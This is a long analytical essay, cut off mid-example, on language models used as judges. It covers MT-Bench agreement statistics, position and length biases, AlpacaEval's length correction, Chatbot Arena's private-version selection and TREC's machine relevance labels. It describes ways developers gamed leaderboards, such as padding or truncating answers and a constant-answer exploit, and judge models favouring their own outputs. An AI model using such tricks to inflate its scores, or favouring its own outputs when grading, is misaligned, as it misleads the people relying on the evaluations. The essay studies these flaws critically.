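The researchers tried three ways of judging. In pairwise comparison, GPT-4 read two answers and chose one or declared a tie. In single-answer grading, it read one answer and scored it from 1 to 10. In reference-guided grading, it also received a worked solution, which helps with mathematics. They ran each pairwise comparison twice, switching the order of the answers, and counted a win only if GPT-4 chose the same answer both times. They treated conflicting verdicts as ties.

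These are the results for the first answer in each conversation:

| Who is compared | Agreement, everything included | Votes | Agreement, ties and conflicts dropped | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and a human rater | 66% | 1,343 | 85% | 859 |
| Two human raters | 63% | 721 | 81% | 479 |
| Claude-v1 and a human rater | 54% | 1,341 | 85% | 648 |
| Random guessing | 33% | | 50% | |

The "over 80% agreement" reported in the study's abstract excludes comparisons in which the human rater saw no clear winner, GPT-4 saw none, or GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was switched. These make up 484 of GPT-4's 1,343 comparisons with human votes, or 36%. The published percentages imply that GPT-4 and the human rater agreed on only about a third of them.

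The two sets of figures have different chance levels, so a fair comparison has to correct for them. The simple correction below assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the possible verdicts, whereas Cohen's kappa uses how often each rater actually gave each verdict.

Everything included: GPT-4 and human (0.66 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.49; two humans (0.63 − 0.33) / 0.67 ≈ 0.45

Ties and conflicts dropped: GPT-4 and human (0.85 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.70; two humans (0.81 − 0.50) / 0.50 = 0.62

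GPT-4 agreed with a rater slightly more often than another rater did under either method, except on the follow-up questions when all cases were included. There, two raters agreed 67% of the time, and GPT-4 agreed with a rater 66% of the time. The study therefore supports the claim that GPT-4 could stand in for one of these raters about as well as another rater could. It gives less support to the idea that GPT-4 matches human preferences more than 80% of the time, because that figure leaves out the difficult cases.

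The selection made a large difference for Claude-v1. With everything included, it agreed with people 12 percentage points less often than GPT-4 did. With ties and conflicts dropped, both models agreed with people 85% of the time, because Claude-v1's many order-dependent verdicts no longer counted. The gap also narrowed on a separate sample of 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between two anonymous chatbots. Dropping ties and conflicts there raised GPT-4's agreement with users from 64% to 87% and Claude-v1's from 53% to 84%.

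Agreement between two people also understates what a good grader could achieve. Suppose three people vote A, A and B. Only one of the three pairs agrees, but a grader that chooses A agrees with two of the three people. GPT-4 can therefore beat the human figure by choosing the majority answer. Zheng and colleagues point this out and offer a higher standard, the agreement between a single rater and the majority. It was 81% with ties included, compared with 66% for GPT-4, and 90% without ties, compared with 85% for GPT-4. This standard is a little too high because each rater's own vote counts towards the majority.

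### Easy contests and close rivals

The 85% agreement is an average that includes contests between very unequal models. LLaMA-13B was not trained for conversation and in one example kept repeating the same phrase about the money supply, while GPT-4 was the best chatbot available. When Zheng and colleagues calculated agreement separately for each pair of models, excluding ties, it rose from 70% for closely matched pairs to nearly 100% for the most unequal ones.

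A grader needs little skill to produce much of that rise. If people prefer model A's answers to model B's on 95% of questions, a grader that always chooses A without reading will agree with them 95% of the time, compared with 52% if people prefer A on only 52% of questions. When the models are unequal, a grader that reads the answers also has an easier task, because the worse answer has obvious faults.

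Researchers often want to compare close rivals, such as a model and a slightly improved version of it. For these comparisons, the relevant agreement rate is 70%, or 0.40 after correction for chance. Suppose people would prefer the new version on 55% of questions, and GPT-4 gives the human verdict 70% of the time, with its errors falling equally in both directions. GPT-4 would then prefer the new version only 52% of the time (0.55 × 0.70 + 0.45 × 0.30). With MT-Bench's 80 questions, the margin of error is about 11 points either way, which is too wide to detect the improvement. Detecting it would take several thousand questions. But if the errors are biased, for example towards longer answers, extra questions only make the wrong result look more certain.

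### Tests of position, length and arithmetic

To measure position bias, Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice and asked graders to compare the two very similar answers in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude-v1 in only 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. The test was deliberately hard, since even a person might struggle to choose between the answers. GPT-4 was consistent on 86% of the mathematics and coding questions but on only 42% of the writing questions and 36% of those about the humanities, where there is less to check. Adding three examples of good judgments to the prompt raised its overall consistency to 77.5%, but its agreement with people barely changed, and the longer prompts cost four times as much.

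Verbosity bias is a preference for longer answers regardless of quality. The researchers took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 reword each list without adding information, and put the reworded list in front of the original, so that every point appeared twice. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 preferred the padded answer in 91% of cases, while GPT-4 did in 9%.

GPT-4's good result shows that it could spot plain repetition, but it could still have favored longer answers. In an example from Hugging Face, the task was to name the genre of *Love in the Time of Cholera*. A person answered "Fiction". A chatbot called Koala wrote a paragraph that described the novel's heroine, Fermina Daza, as one of two men in love with the same woman. GPT-4 strongly preferred the paragraph and called it more detailed and accurate. AlpacaEval, another leaderboard, later added a statistical correction for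 length.

That evaluation covered 327 prompts and four open chatbots, with human raters supplied by Scale AI. GPT-4 ranked the chatbots in the same order as the raters, but its scores for individual comparisons had correlations with theirs of only 0.60 for brainstorming, 0.40 for summaries and 0.33 for code. When the researchers told GPT-4 about its position bias and instructed it to be fair, its bias reversed. GPT-4 also ranked answers by trained human writers below those of three of the four chatbots. The raters had not compared the writers' answers with the chatbots', so this ranking, though surprising, may not be wrong.

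GPT-4 was a poor grader of elementary mathematics, even when it could solve the problem. In one question a man buys five books at $20, three at $30 and two at $45. Asked directly, GPT-4 gave the correct total of $280. When asked to compare two wrong answers, $115 and $295, it judged $295 correct and produced a calculation to match. Over ten such questions, each graded twice with the order of the answers swapped, it accepted a wrong answer 14 times out of 20. Telling it to solve the problem first reduced the failures to 6, although it sometimes copied a mistake from the answer it was grading. The failures fell to 3 when it solved the problem without seeing the answers, then graded them against its own solution.

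GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude-v1 gave its own a win rate about 25% higher. GPT-3.5 did not favour its own answers, and the researchers considered the data too limited to determine whether the models had a self-preference.

### Raters who saw GPT-4's verdict

When voting on MT-Bench, raters who disagreed with GPT-4 saw a notice with a contrary judgment and its reasons, and had to say whether it was reasonable. They called GPT-4's judgment reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their vote in 34%. Zheng and colleagues concluded that GPT-4 may help people judge better.

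It may, since a rater who skims two long answers can easily miss a fault that GPT-4 points out. But the same result would appear if GPT-4 were merely persuasive. To tell the two apart, the researchers would have needed to show some raters a well-written argument for the worse answer or check the changed votes against an independent standard, and they did neither. GPT-4 had also explained the $295 total clearly and confidently, though that total was wrong.

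Human ratings can test a grader only if the raters have not seen its verdicts. If the 66% agreement is based on the original votes, and a third of the raters who disagreed with GPT-4 had switched to its verdict, agreement would have risen to about 78% without any change in GPT-4.

### From "over 80%" to a leaderboard

Later in June, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* added MT-Bench scores to its public ranking of chatbots. GPT-4 graded each answer on its own from 1 to 10, which avoids position bias and takes far fewer judgments than comparing answers in pairs. On the first question of each MT-Bench conversation, this method had agreed with people 60% of the time with ties included, compared with 66% for pairwise comparison. Without mentioning ties, the post said that strong judges achieved over 80% agreement with human preferences and could approximate them "if used carefully".

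The leaderboard also showed ratings based on 42,000 votes by Chatbot Arena users, so readers could often compare GPT-4's grades with people's preferences. The two measures broadly agreed but sometimes ranked close rivals differently. GPT-3.5 scored 7.94 on MT-Bench and Claude-v1 scored 7.90, but users' votes put Claude-v1 ahead by 48 Elo points, which implies they would prefer it about 57% of the time. Users ask different questions from those in MT-Bench, so GPT-4 was not necessarily wrong. Eleven models in the table had no user rating, including Vicuna-33B, which LMSYS introduced in the same post and which had the highest MT-Bench score of any open model. For those eleven, GPT-4's grade was the only measure of chat quality and served as ground truth.

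LMSYS's own research showed that a model's MT-Bench score could rise sharply while its score on a test of knowledge barely improved. When Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on about 3,000 selected conversations with GPT-4, its MT-Bench score rose from 2.74 to 5.95 out of 10, but its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Training on the full set of 257,000 conversation segments raised MMLU to 47.1 but left MT-Bench almost unchanged at 6.00. A reader who took MT-Bench as a measure of general ability would have missed this difference between the two fine-tuned models. The researchers said that a small dataset could quickly teach a model a style that GPT-4 rated highly, and they recommended using both kinds of test. Style does matter to users, and LLaMA without such training was a poor chatbot.

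Others who repeated the 80% figure tended to leave out its conditions. Wolfe's *Using LLMs for Evaluation*, a guide to the method, says that strong judges "can very accurately measure human preferences" and that GPT-4's 80% agreement matches the agreement among human annotators. The guide later discusses biases, but this passage presents a result about six chatbots, 80 questions and the clear-cut votes as a general property of strong models. *LLMs instead of Human Judges?* (2024) is more careful, listing the study among those that found models to be generally effective evaluators but calling the overall evidence mixed. According to Chehbouni and colleagues, early demonstrations that AI graders correlate with human judgments laid the groundwork for the graders' widespread adoption in universities and industry.

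A later version of that 2024 paper, Bavaresco (2025), tests how far such a result applies to other tasks by comparing models with people on more than 70,000 items from many kinds of task. Models matched people well on some tasks, such as judging whether an answer follows instructions, but their performance varied across tasks and even within them. Researchers therefore can't use the MT-Bench figure to predict how well a grader will do on a new task.

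### Graders since 2023

The bias rates above are for the 2023 versions of GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1, and should not be applied to current graders. The mistakes in elementary arithmetic are especially unlikely to recur, because models have become far better at mathematics. Bavaresco found that GPT-4o, a successor to GPT-4, matched human judgments better than most other models did, though large open models came close.

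Position bias persisted in later graders. *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (2024) reports that its grader strongly favoured one of the lettered options even after the two answers were swapped, and that which option it favoured depended on the wording of the question. The paper uses the probabilities behind each verdict to count a preference only as far as it holds in both orders. If the grader gives an answer a 70% chance of being better when it comes first but only 30% when it comes second, the method keeps the 30%. It does the same for the other answer and for a tie, then rescales the three results to add up to 1.

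Other researchers still use the simpler rule from the MT-Bench study. *Dynamic Commonsense Coordination for Empathetic Response Generation* (2026) had its grader judge 500 pairs of replies in both orders, for a total of 1,000 calls, and recorded a win only when the verdicts matched. The paper counted a pair as a tie whenever the verdict changed with the order, so the final results don't distinguish these pairs from ones the grader rated equal.

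## AlpacaEval, a leaderboard scored by a model

In May 2023, researchers at Stanford released AlpacaEval, a leaderboard that ranked chatbots by a model's judgments alone. Any developer could submit an entry. AlpacaEval grew out of AlpacaFarm, a project that used language models to imitate crowd workers and involved many of the same people. When LMSYS added GPT-4's grades to its own leaderboard in June, it listed them beside ratings from human voters.

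### AlpacaFarm's simulated crowd

Researchers who wanted to compare methods of training on human feedback needed new human labels for each experiment. Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023), in *AlpacaFarm*, replaced the people with 13 simulated annotators, which they made by giving OpenAI's models different prompts and examples. They then reversed a random 25% of the labels used in training. If the annotators would choose answer A with probability p, the reversals change this to

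0.75p + 0.25(1 − p) = 0.25 + 0.5p

A 70% preference becomes 60%, while 50% stays at 50%. The better answer still wins more often, but each label is less reliable.

They added these errors because real labels contain them. With human labels, training harder against a reward model improved the chatbot and then made it worse, as in OpenAI's earlier experiments. The noisy simulated labels produced the same pattern. Labels from a single GPT-4 prompt did not, although they matched human choices more often than the noisy labels did. A researcher who relied on the single-prompt labels would have concluded that much heavier optimisation was safe.

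Crowd workers cost $300 per thousand comparisons, while the simulated annotators cost $6 when used in training and $12 when used in evaluation. Without the added noise, the simulated annotators matched the majority vote of three workers 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another worker and 50% for guessing. The researchers had selected these 16 workers from 34 applicants because their choices agreed with the researchers' own more than 70% of the time.

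The most important test was whether the simulation ranked training methods as people did. Dubois and colleagues trained chatbots on simulated labels and scored them with simulated annotators, then repeated the process with human labels and human annotators. Across 11 systems, including some ready-made ones, the two rankings had a Spearman correlation of 0.98. This strongly validated the simulation on the study's own task, but simulated labels were not a good substitute for human ones in training. People preferred the answers of the chatbot trained on noisy simulated labels to those of OpenAI's text-davinci-003 in 43% of cases. The figure was 44% before that training and 55% for a chatbot trained on human labels.

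### A win rate against one opponent

AlpacaEval kept AlpacaFarm's test set but used a single GPT-4 judge without added noise. The set has 805 instructions from five public collections, including Vicuna's 80 questions. For each instruction, GPT-4 compares the chatbot's answer with a stored answer from text-davinci-003, shown in random order, and picks the better one. The chatbot's win rate is the share of instructions on which GPT-4 picks its answer. On an early version of the leaderboard, ChatGPT had a win rate of 86.1% and Vicuna-13B had 70.4%.

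The maintainers checked GPT-4 against about 650 comparisons that four crowd workers had each judged. They compared every judge with the majority of three workers, and included a rule that always picks the longer answer:

| Judge | Agreement with the majority | Cost per 1,000 comparisons | Picks the longer answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, with AlpacaEval's prompt | 69.2% | $13.60 | 68% |
| One crowd worker | 65.7% | $300 | 64% |
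| Always the longer answer | 62.2% | $0 | 100% |

GPT-4 matched the majority better than a single worker did. But a rule that simply picked the longer answer came within 3.5 points of the worker, so the test could hardly distinguish careful reading from a preference for longer answers. AlpacaEval's maintainers said in their documentation that the workers tended to favour style over factual accuracy, and suspected that their way of collecting labels was partly to blame. The leaderboard's website nonetheless called the workers' labels "ground truth human annotations".

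The maintainers at first didn't correct for the length bias because people also preferred longer answers. That was reasonable while nobody was writing answers to score well with GPT-4, but a public leaderboard gave developers a reason to lengthen answers just to raise their scores.

*Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) showed how easily asking a model for more or less detail could change its win rate. By then AlpacaEval 2.0 used GPT-4 Turbo as both the judge and the opponent, so GPT-4 Turbo's own win rate was 50% by definition. Telling it to answer with as much detail as possible raised its win rate to 64.3%, and telling it to be concise lowered it to 22.9%. The same request for detail raised Claude 2.1 from 15.7% to 24.4%, well above the 15.8% of a standard version of GPT-4.

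### What the score would be at equal length

Dubois and colleagues corrected for this with a logistic regression, a formula that predicts the probability that the judge will prefer the chatbot's answer:

P(chatbot preferred) = σ(θ + φ tanh(Δ/s) + ψγ)

Here σ is the function that turned differences in reward into probabilities. θ measures how much better the chatbot is than its opponent overall. Δ is the difference in length between the two answers, s is the typical size of that difference, and φ measures how strongly length affects the chatbot's chances of winning. The tanh function levels off, so the thousandth extra word counts for less than the tenth. γ measures how hard the instruction is for the opponent, and ψ measures how much that matters for this chatbot.

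After fitting the formula to the judge's verdicts, they set Δ to zero and averaged the predictions over all 805 instructions to estimate the win rate if every pair of answers had been the same length. Suppose that on one instruction θ is −0.4, the length term is 0.6 and the last term is zero. The judge would then prefer the chatbot's answer with probability σ(0.2), or 55%. Without the length term, the probability is σ(−0.4), or 40%.

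GPT-4 Turbo's win rate now varied only from 41.9% to 51.6% with the same instructions about detail. One version of GPT-4 whose answers averaged 1,140 characters rose 20 places, while several open models that wrote more than 2,000 characters fell eight places. Dubois and colleagues thought these changes were consistent with developers of open models having exploited the length bias.

The regression doesn't distinguish padding from a longer answer that is better because it covers more. It also gave developers a new way to cheat, which was to cut weak answers short so that the formula would attribute their losses to length. In a test, this raised the score of a set of GPT-4's answers from 3.7% to 25.9%. The researchers limited the size of φ to discourage it, which brought the score down to 12.2%. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) found that changing the length limits given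 to one model still moved its corrected win rate between 23% and 29%.

AlpacaEval also had weaknesses besides length bias. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (2024) reports that giving the same answer to every instruction, with no relation to what was asked, reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%.

### Chatbot Arena as the standard

To show that their correction worked, Dubois and colleagues compared AlpacaEval's ranking with Chatbot Arena's, which is based on user votes. The correction raised the Spearman correlation between the two rankings from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models. The improvement fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07), but it still suggests that GPT-4 Turbo's judgments favored length more than Arena users' votes did.

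AlpacaFarm had validated its AI grader by comparing individual verdicts with those of people judging the same answers. The Stanford team now compared AlpacaEval's leaderboard with that of Arena, whose voters had asked different questions. They called Arena a "silver standard" because its users might also judge by surface features.

Other researchers could then cite this validation instead of doing their own. *RainbowPO* (2024), a paper on a training method, describes AlpacaEval as "validated against 20K human annotations" and repeats the correlation with Arena. Those annotations compared 22 older models with text-davinci-003, so they provide little evidence that GPT-4 Turbo can tell newer and better chatbots apart.

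A year later, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) questioned Arena itself in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Several of them worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they began the study after concluding that Arena was showing Cohere's model to too few users. They examined two million votes and found that some companies tested many private versions of a model and published only the score of the one they released. Meta had 27 private versions on the site shortly before it released Llama 4.

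Even if all the versions are equally good, picking the one with the highest score selects for luck. Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting the same model twice under different names. The two entries scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. They also submitted two slightly different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,059 and 1,097.

Arena's operators replied that the first two scores were within each other's margin of error. This is true but doesn't answer the objection, because a company can still benefit from the noise by publishing the higher score. The margins were about 20 points either way, which implies a standard error of roughly 10 points. With errors of that size, a company that tested identical models would gain about 6 points on average by publishing the higher of two scores, and about 20 by publishing the highest of 27.

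The operators had a better case on the size and duration of the effect. They estimated that the best of 50 versions would gain about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and said the gain would disappear as new users voted. Singh and colleagues had simulated much larger gains, reported as about 100 points for 10 versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note disputing the simulation, argues that the simulated result depended entirely on how much the researchers assumed the versions varied. It adds that a benchmark is partly meant to help developers find a truly better version.

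The operators also said their testing policy had been public since March 2024 and was open to every company. They promised to mark some scores as provisional until new votes came in. Singh and colleagues wanted them to publish every score and limit each company to about three private versions at a time. The blogger Simon Willison was disappointed that the operators' first response did not address companies choosing their best result.

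A version of a model can also be better at winning votes without being better in general. In April 2025, Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Arena then added the version available on Hugging Face. Developers could therefore compete for human votes much as they competed for high scores from GPT-4.

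Companies with more entries also collect more of the users' questions, which they can train on. When Singh and colleagues increased the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70%, its win rate on the Arena-Hard benchmark rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Arena's operators objected that Arena-Hard uses a language model as its judge instead of human votes. Singh and colleagues had relied on Arena-Hard's high correlation with Arena, the same kind of evidence that supported AlpacaEval.

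The 0.98 correlation may still be correct, because shifts of 10 or 20 points would barely change a ranking that runs from the weakest open models to GPT-4. The shifts matter when comparing neighbouring entries, which is where developers most want to claim a win.

### Preferring one's own writing

AlpacaEval's judge also scored models from its own family. The MT-Bench researchers lacked the data to say whether graders favour their own answers. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested this with summaries that people, GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 wrote for 2,000 news articles. They showed each model its own summary beside another and asked it to pick the better one or, in a separate test, the one it had written. They presented each pair in both orders and averaged the answers, because swapping the order reversed GPT-4's preference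 in 25% of cases and Llama 2's in 89%.

A model may prefer its own summaries because they are better, not because it is biased. But suppose GPT-4 prefers its own summaries to GPT-3.5's 70% of the time, and GPT-3.5 prefers its own to GPT-4's 60% of the time. At least one model must be overrating its own summaries, because the two shares add up to more than 100%. Panickssery and colleagues found totals above 100% for every pair of models, which is evidence of self-preference even without human ratings, though it doesn't show how much each model contributes.

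Panickssery and colleagues found that GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy. After training on examples from 500 articles, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 did so with over 90% accuracy, and the better a model became at recognising its summaries, the more it preferred them. The researchers also labelled each summary with its author. On one of the two sets of articles, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the summary labelled as its own, even when the labels were swapped. The labels had no clear effect on the other set. The researchers say they have not proved that recognition causes the preference.

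Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues ranked five models on AlpacaEval with three judges, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large, and got the same order each time. Both Claude and Mistral rated GPT-4 Turbo's answers above their own. However, Claude's lead over Mistral was 7.7 points when GPT-4 Turbo judged, 15.1 when Claude judged and 2.0 when Mistral judged. A bias of that size would not change whether GPT-4 Turbo beat GPT-3.5, but it could easily change which of two similar models came out ahead.

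### Preference leakage

A judge can also favour models trained on its output. Many developers train chatbots on text from the same leading models that serve as judges. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 each answer 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback. They trained separate copies of two smaller models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B, on each set of answers. The three large models then judged the trained copies against each other.

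Each student had two win rates, one from the judge that had taught it and one from the rival judge. Li and colleagues calculated how far the first exceeded the average of the two, as a percentage of that average. They then averaged the results for the two students in a pair to get the leakage score. If a student's average win rate is 50%, a score of 18.4% means that its teacher gives it about 59% and the other judge about 41%.

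| Teachers and judges | Mistral, AlpacaEval | Mistral, Arena-Hard | Qwen, AlpacaEval | Qwen, Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini | 18.4% | 28.7% | 18.6% | 37.1% |
| Llama and Gemini | 19.8% | 13.1% | 18.4% | 25.4% |
| GPT-4o and Llama | 1.4% | −1.5% | 2.3% | 1.0% |

The bias was large whenever Gemini was involved and almost absent between GPT-4o and Llama, possibly because GPT-4o and Llama score answers similarly. If so, swapping one for the other would not provide an independent check. Smaller student models showed more leakage, and Li and colleagues suggest that these models mostly pick up repeated surface features such as formatting. The main experiment had no human ratings, so it shows that judges tended to rate their own students higher than other judges did, but not which judge was closer to human opinion.

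AlpacaEval's maintainers had warned in its documentation of a possible bias towards models trained on the judge's outputs, but they thought the effect was smaller than the bias towards longer answers. Li and colleagues' results suggest that it can still be large enough to change a ranking. It is also harder to correct than length bias, because anyone can measure an answer's length but companies seldom disclose their training data.

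### A development tool with a public ranking

The maintainers defended AlpacaEval as a quick, cheap stand-in for human evaluation on simple instructions. A run of version 2.0 took under three minutes and cost less than $10, so a developer could test many changes in a day. The maintainers wrote in the documentation that it should not replace human evaluation in important decisions, such as whether to release a model, and recommended that users check the judge against human labels on their own instructions.

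That is a good defence of the software but a weaker one of the leaderboard. AlpacaFarm had shown that simulated judges could help researchers choose between training methods, and a developer who sees a promising score can still ask people to confirm it. On the leaderboard, the judge's score was the published result. The maintainers invited submissions from everyone but had the resources to verify only models in the top five.

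According to Klu's *What is AlpacaEval?*, an online guide, a fine-tuned version of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters had a length-controlled win rate of 76.7% at the leaderboard's last update, on 27 December 2024. GPT-4o had led a snapshot from July of that year with 57.5%. The snapshots don't record every setting, so they are not a controlled comparison. Still, it seems more likely that developers had learned how to get high scores from GPT-4 Turbo than that such a small model gave better answers than GPT-4o.

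By 2026, the leaderboard had no models from that year or the one before. Its software gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as the judge in August 2025, but those scores aren't comparable with the published ones. OpenAI shut down the original judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, on 26 March 2026, according to its *Deprecations* page, so nobody can now add a model to the old ranking under the same conditions or rerun the original judgments.

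## The dispute over machine relevance judgments in search research

AlpacaEval has ranked chatbots by a model's judgments since its launch. Search researchers, by contrast, already had an annual evaluation with paid human assessors, and in April 2023 eleven of these researchers published arguments for and against using a model to do the assessors' work. The dispute has since involved Microsoft, the US standards agency NIST and many of the field's evaluation specialists, at least one of whom has written papers on both sides.

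### How TREC tests a search engine

NIST has run the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC) every year since the early 1990s. Its organisers give every team the same documents and search requests, called topics. Each team submits one or more runs. A run is one system's ranked list of documents for each topic. Nobody could read the whole collection, so NIST combines the top documents from all the runs into a pool. The person who wrote the topic then reads the pool and decides which documents are relevant. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. Researchers can reuse these labels, called relevance judgments, to score systems built years later.

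Soboroff (2024), in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments*, writes that judging documents for a typical TREC task takes six contractors two to four weeks. At the eighth TREC, assessors spent over 700 hours judging a pool of more than 86,000 documents from 129 systems. This cost about $15,000, or roughly 17 cents and 30 seconds of work per document.

A common score for a run is nDCG, which is highest when the most relevant documents come first and equals 1 for a perfect ordering. To find out whether two sets of labels rank systems in the same way, researchers take every pair of systems and calculate Kendall's tau:

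τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

In 1998 Ellen Voorhees compared rankings of search systems based on different assessors' relevance labels. The assessors often disagreed about single documents, but Kendall's τ between the rankings was 0.94, meaning that only about 3% of system pairs switched order. Since then, search researchers have tended to tolerate disagreement over labels as long as the systems come out in the same order, and supporters of machine labels rely on the same standard.

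### From human judgment to full automation

*Perspectives on Large Language Models for Relevance Judgment* (Faggioli, Dietz and colleagues, 2023) described a range of ways to divide relevance judging between people and models. At one end, people do all the judging, helped at most by highlighted search terms. Next, a model assists, for example by summarising a long document, and a person decides. Further along, a model proposes a label and a person accepts or rejects it, or two models propose labels and a person decides when they differ. At the far end, the model decides alone.

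They also tested fully automated judgment by having GPT-3.5 relabel 10,828 passages from a 2021 TREC task. This cost $111.90, about a cent per passage, while a human label for similar work had cost 25 cents. The model's agreement with the assessors was poor, with a kappa of 0.26 compared with 0.52 between two groups of people in an earlier study. Yet ranking the systems by its labels gave much the same order as ranking them by the assessors' labels, with τ as high as 0.86 and the same run in first place.

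Faggioli and colleagues still argued against replacing human assessors with models. They granted that a model never gets bored, works in many languages and can explain its labels, but objected that a search engine exists to help people, and "LLMs are not people". They also warned that evaluation could become circular, because a model good enough to label documents is good enough to rank them, and a search engine built on that model might get a perfect score when the same model grades it.

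### Microsoft's evidence from searchers

Microsoft had been using models to label Bing search results since late 2022. In *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences*, Thomas, Spielman and colleagues (2023) tested those labels against searchers' own ratings, a better standard than an assessor's opinion. Employees, contractors and members of the public had marked results from their own searches as good, neutral or bad. These ratings gave about 2.5 million pairs in which the searcher preferred one result, and a labeller was accurate on a pair if it scored the preferred result higher.

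| Labeller | Accuracy compared with typical crowd workers | Cost compared with typical crowd workers |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 times |
| Best crowd workers | +19% | 5 times |
| GPT-4 | +28% | One twentieth |

This is some of the strongest evidence for any AI grader, because searchers know what they were looking for and a third party has to guess. It is also hard to check, because the model was an in-house version of GPT-4 and the prompt came from private experiments. The company that published the figures was also saving money on the labels.

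On public TREC data, the results depended heavily on the prompt. Across 32 prompts, kappa between the model and the assessors ranged from 0.20 to 0.64. Asking for separate scores for topic and trustworthiness raised agreement most, while telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered it slightly. When Thomas and colleagues paraphrased the best kind of prompt, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and they could not tell from the wording which paraphrases would do well.

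The model's "relevant" labels were called reliable because 94% of them matched the assessors'. But the sample contained two relevant documents for every irrelevant one, while in the full set of judged documents about 17 in 18 were irrelevant. At the same error rates, only about a third of the model's "relevant" labels on the full set would match the assessors'.

Each week, Bing had trained assessors relabel a sample of the model's labels and investigated any change in the rate of disagreement, so people could still overrule the model. Bing also retrained part of its ranking system on the model's labels and got about six months' worth of improvement in one step. Thomas and colleagues acknowledged that this could eventually train the search engine to reproduce the model's quirks, but they had seen no sign of this yet.

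### UMBRELA at TREC 2024

Outsiders could not use Microsoft's labeller, so researchers at the University of Waterloo, with a Microsoft co-author, built a free imitation called UMBRELA, short for "UMbrela is the Bing RELevance Assessor" (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024, *UMBRELA*). The tool sends a query and a passage to GPT-4o, which grades the passage from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (perfectly relevant).

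The full trial took place at TREC that year, on a task with 301 topics drawn from recent Bing searches. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Pradeep and colleagues, 2024) compared four procedures on 77 runs from 19 teams. NIST assessors judged some topics unaided. For other topics, they judged only the passages that UMBRELA had not filtered out as irrelevant, and for others they corrected UMBRELA's grades. The fourth procedure used UMBRELA's grades alone.

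On the 27 topics that assessors judged unaided, the ranking of runs based on UMBRELA's labels closely matched the ranking based on the assessors' labels. Kendall's τ between the two was 0.89 when runs were scored by nDCG over the first 20 passages, and 0.94 over the first 100. When runs were ranked on each topic separately, τ over the first 20 averaged only 0.55, so the close match depended on averaging scores across topics. The researchers concluded that UMBRELA's labels "can replace fully manual judgments" for ranking runs, and that having people filter or correct the labels had no obvious benefit.

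The second conclusion is weaker than the first. UMBRELA and the unaided assessors labelled the same 27 topics, but the assessors helped by UMBRELA labelled different ones. Changing the topics changes the ranking of the systems by itself, so the comparison put the mixed procedures at a disadvantage.

UMBRELA also tended to give higher grades than people did. It gave the top grade to 384 passages that the unaided assessors put one grade lower, while both gave the top grade to only 263. Some disagreements depended on interpretation, such as whether a page on recycling batteries answers a question about electronic devices. The budget didn't cover a second assessor for each topic, so nobody knows how closely two people would have agreed on this material.

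### Soboroff's ceiling

Soboroff co-wrote that study. Two months before it came out, he had published the text of a talk that argued against the practice altogether. He gave the talk at a 2024 workshop whose programme included *LLMJudge* (2024), a challenge organised by Microsoft and four universities in which teams used models to try to reproduce TREC's labels.

He starts by observing that judging relevance and retrieving documents are the same task. In both, a person or system reads a request and a document and predicts whether they match. An evaluation compares one set of predictions with another that is treated as the truth. This second set, the answer key, gets a perfect score by definition, and a system that finds a relevant document loses points if the key wrongly marks it as irrelevant. Using a model's labels therefore "handicaps the evaluation by setting that LLM as a ceiling on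 performance", and a better model released later will look worse than the one that wrote the key.

Soboroff admits that human labels impose a ceiling too, but he considers that ceiling acceptable because search engines are supposed to understand documents as well as people do. In 2001 he and two colleagues tested labels made without human judges. They marked random documents from TREC pools as relevant, and the best systems looked like the worst. Later researchers explained that popular documents had entered the pool through many systems, so the method rewarded systems for finding what the others found.

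A ceiling on scores does not always change the ranking, though. Suppose a key labels 90% of documents correctly, two systems label 95% and 92% correctly, and all their errors are independent. The better system will match the key on 86% of documents (0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10) and the other on 83.6%, so both scores are too low but the order is right. A third system that uses the same model as the key is right only 90% of the time, yet it matches the key on every document and ranks first. Shared errors cause this misranking, and Soboroff expects them because search engines increasingly contain the models that would do the labelling.

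He would allow a model to write labels if it had information that the competing systems lacked, such as human judgments on the same topics. He also suggests using models to look for assessors' mistakes.

### A high correlation with the wrong winner

Suppose human labels rank ten systems from A, the best, to J. A model ranks them C, B, A and then D to J in the correct order. Of the 45 pairs, only A–B, A–C and B–C are reversed, so

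τ = (42 − 3) / 45 ≈ 0.87

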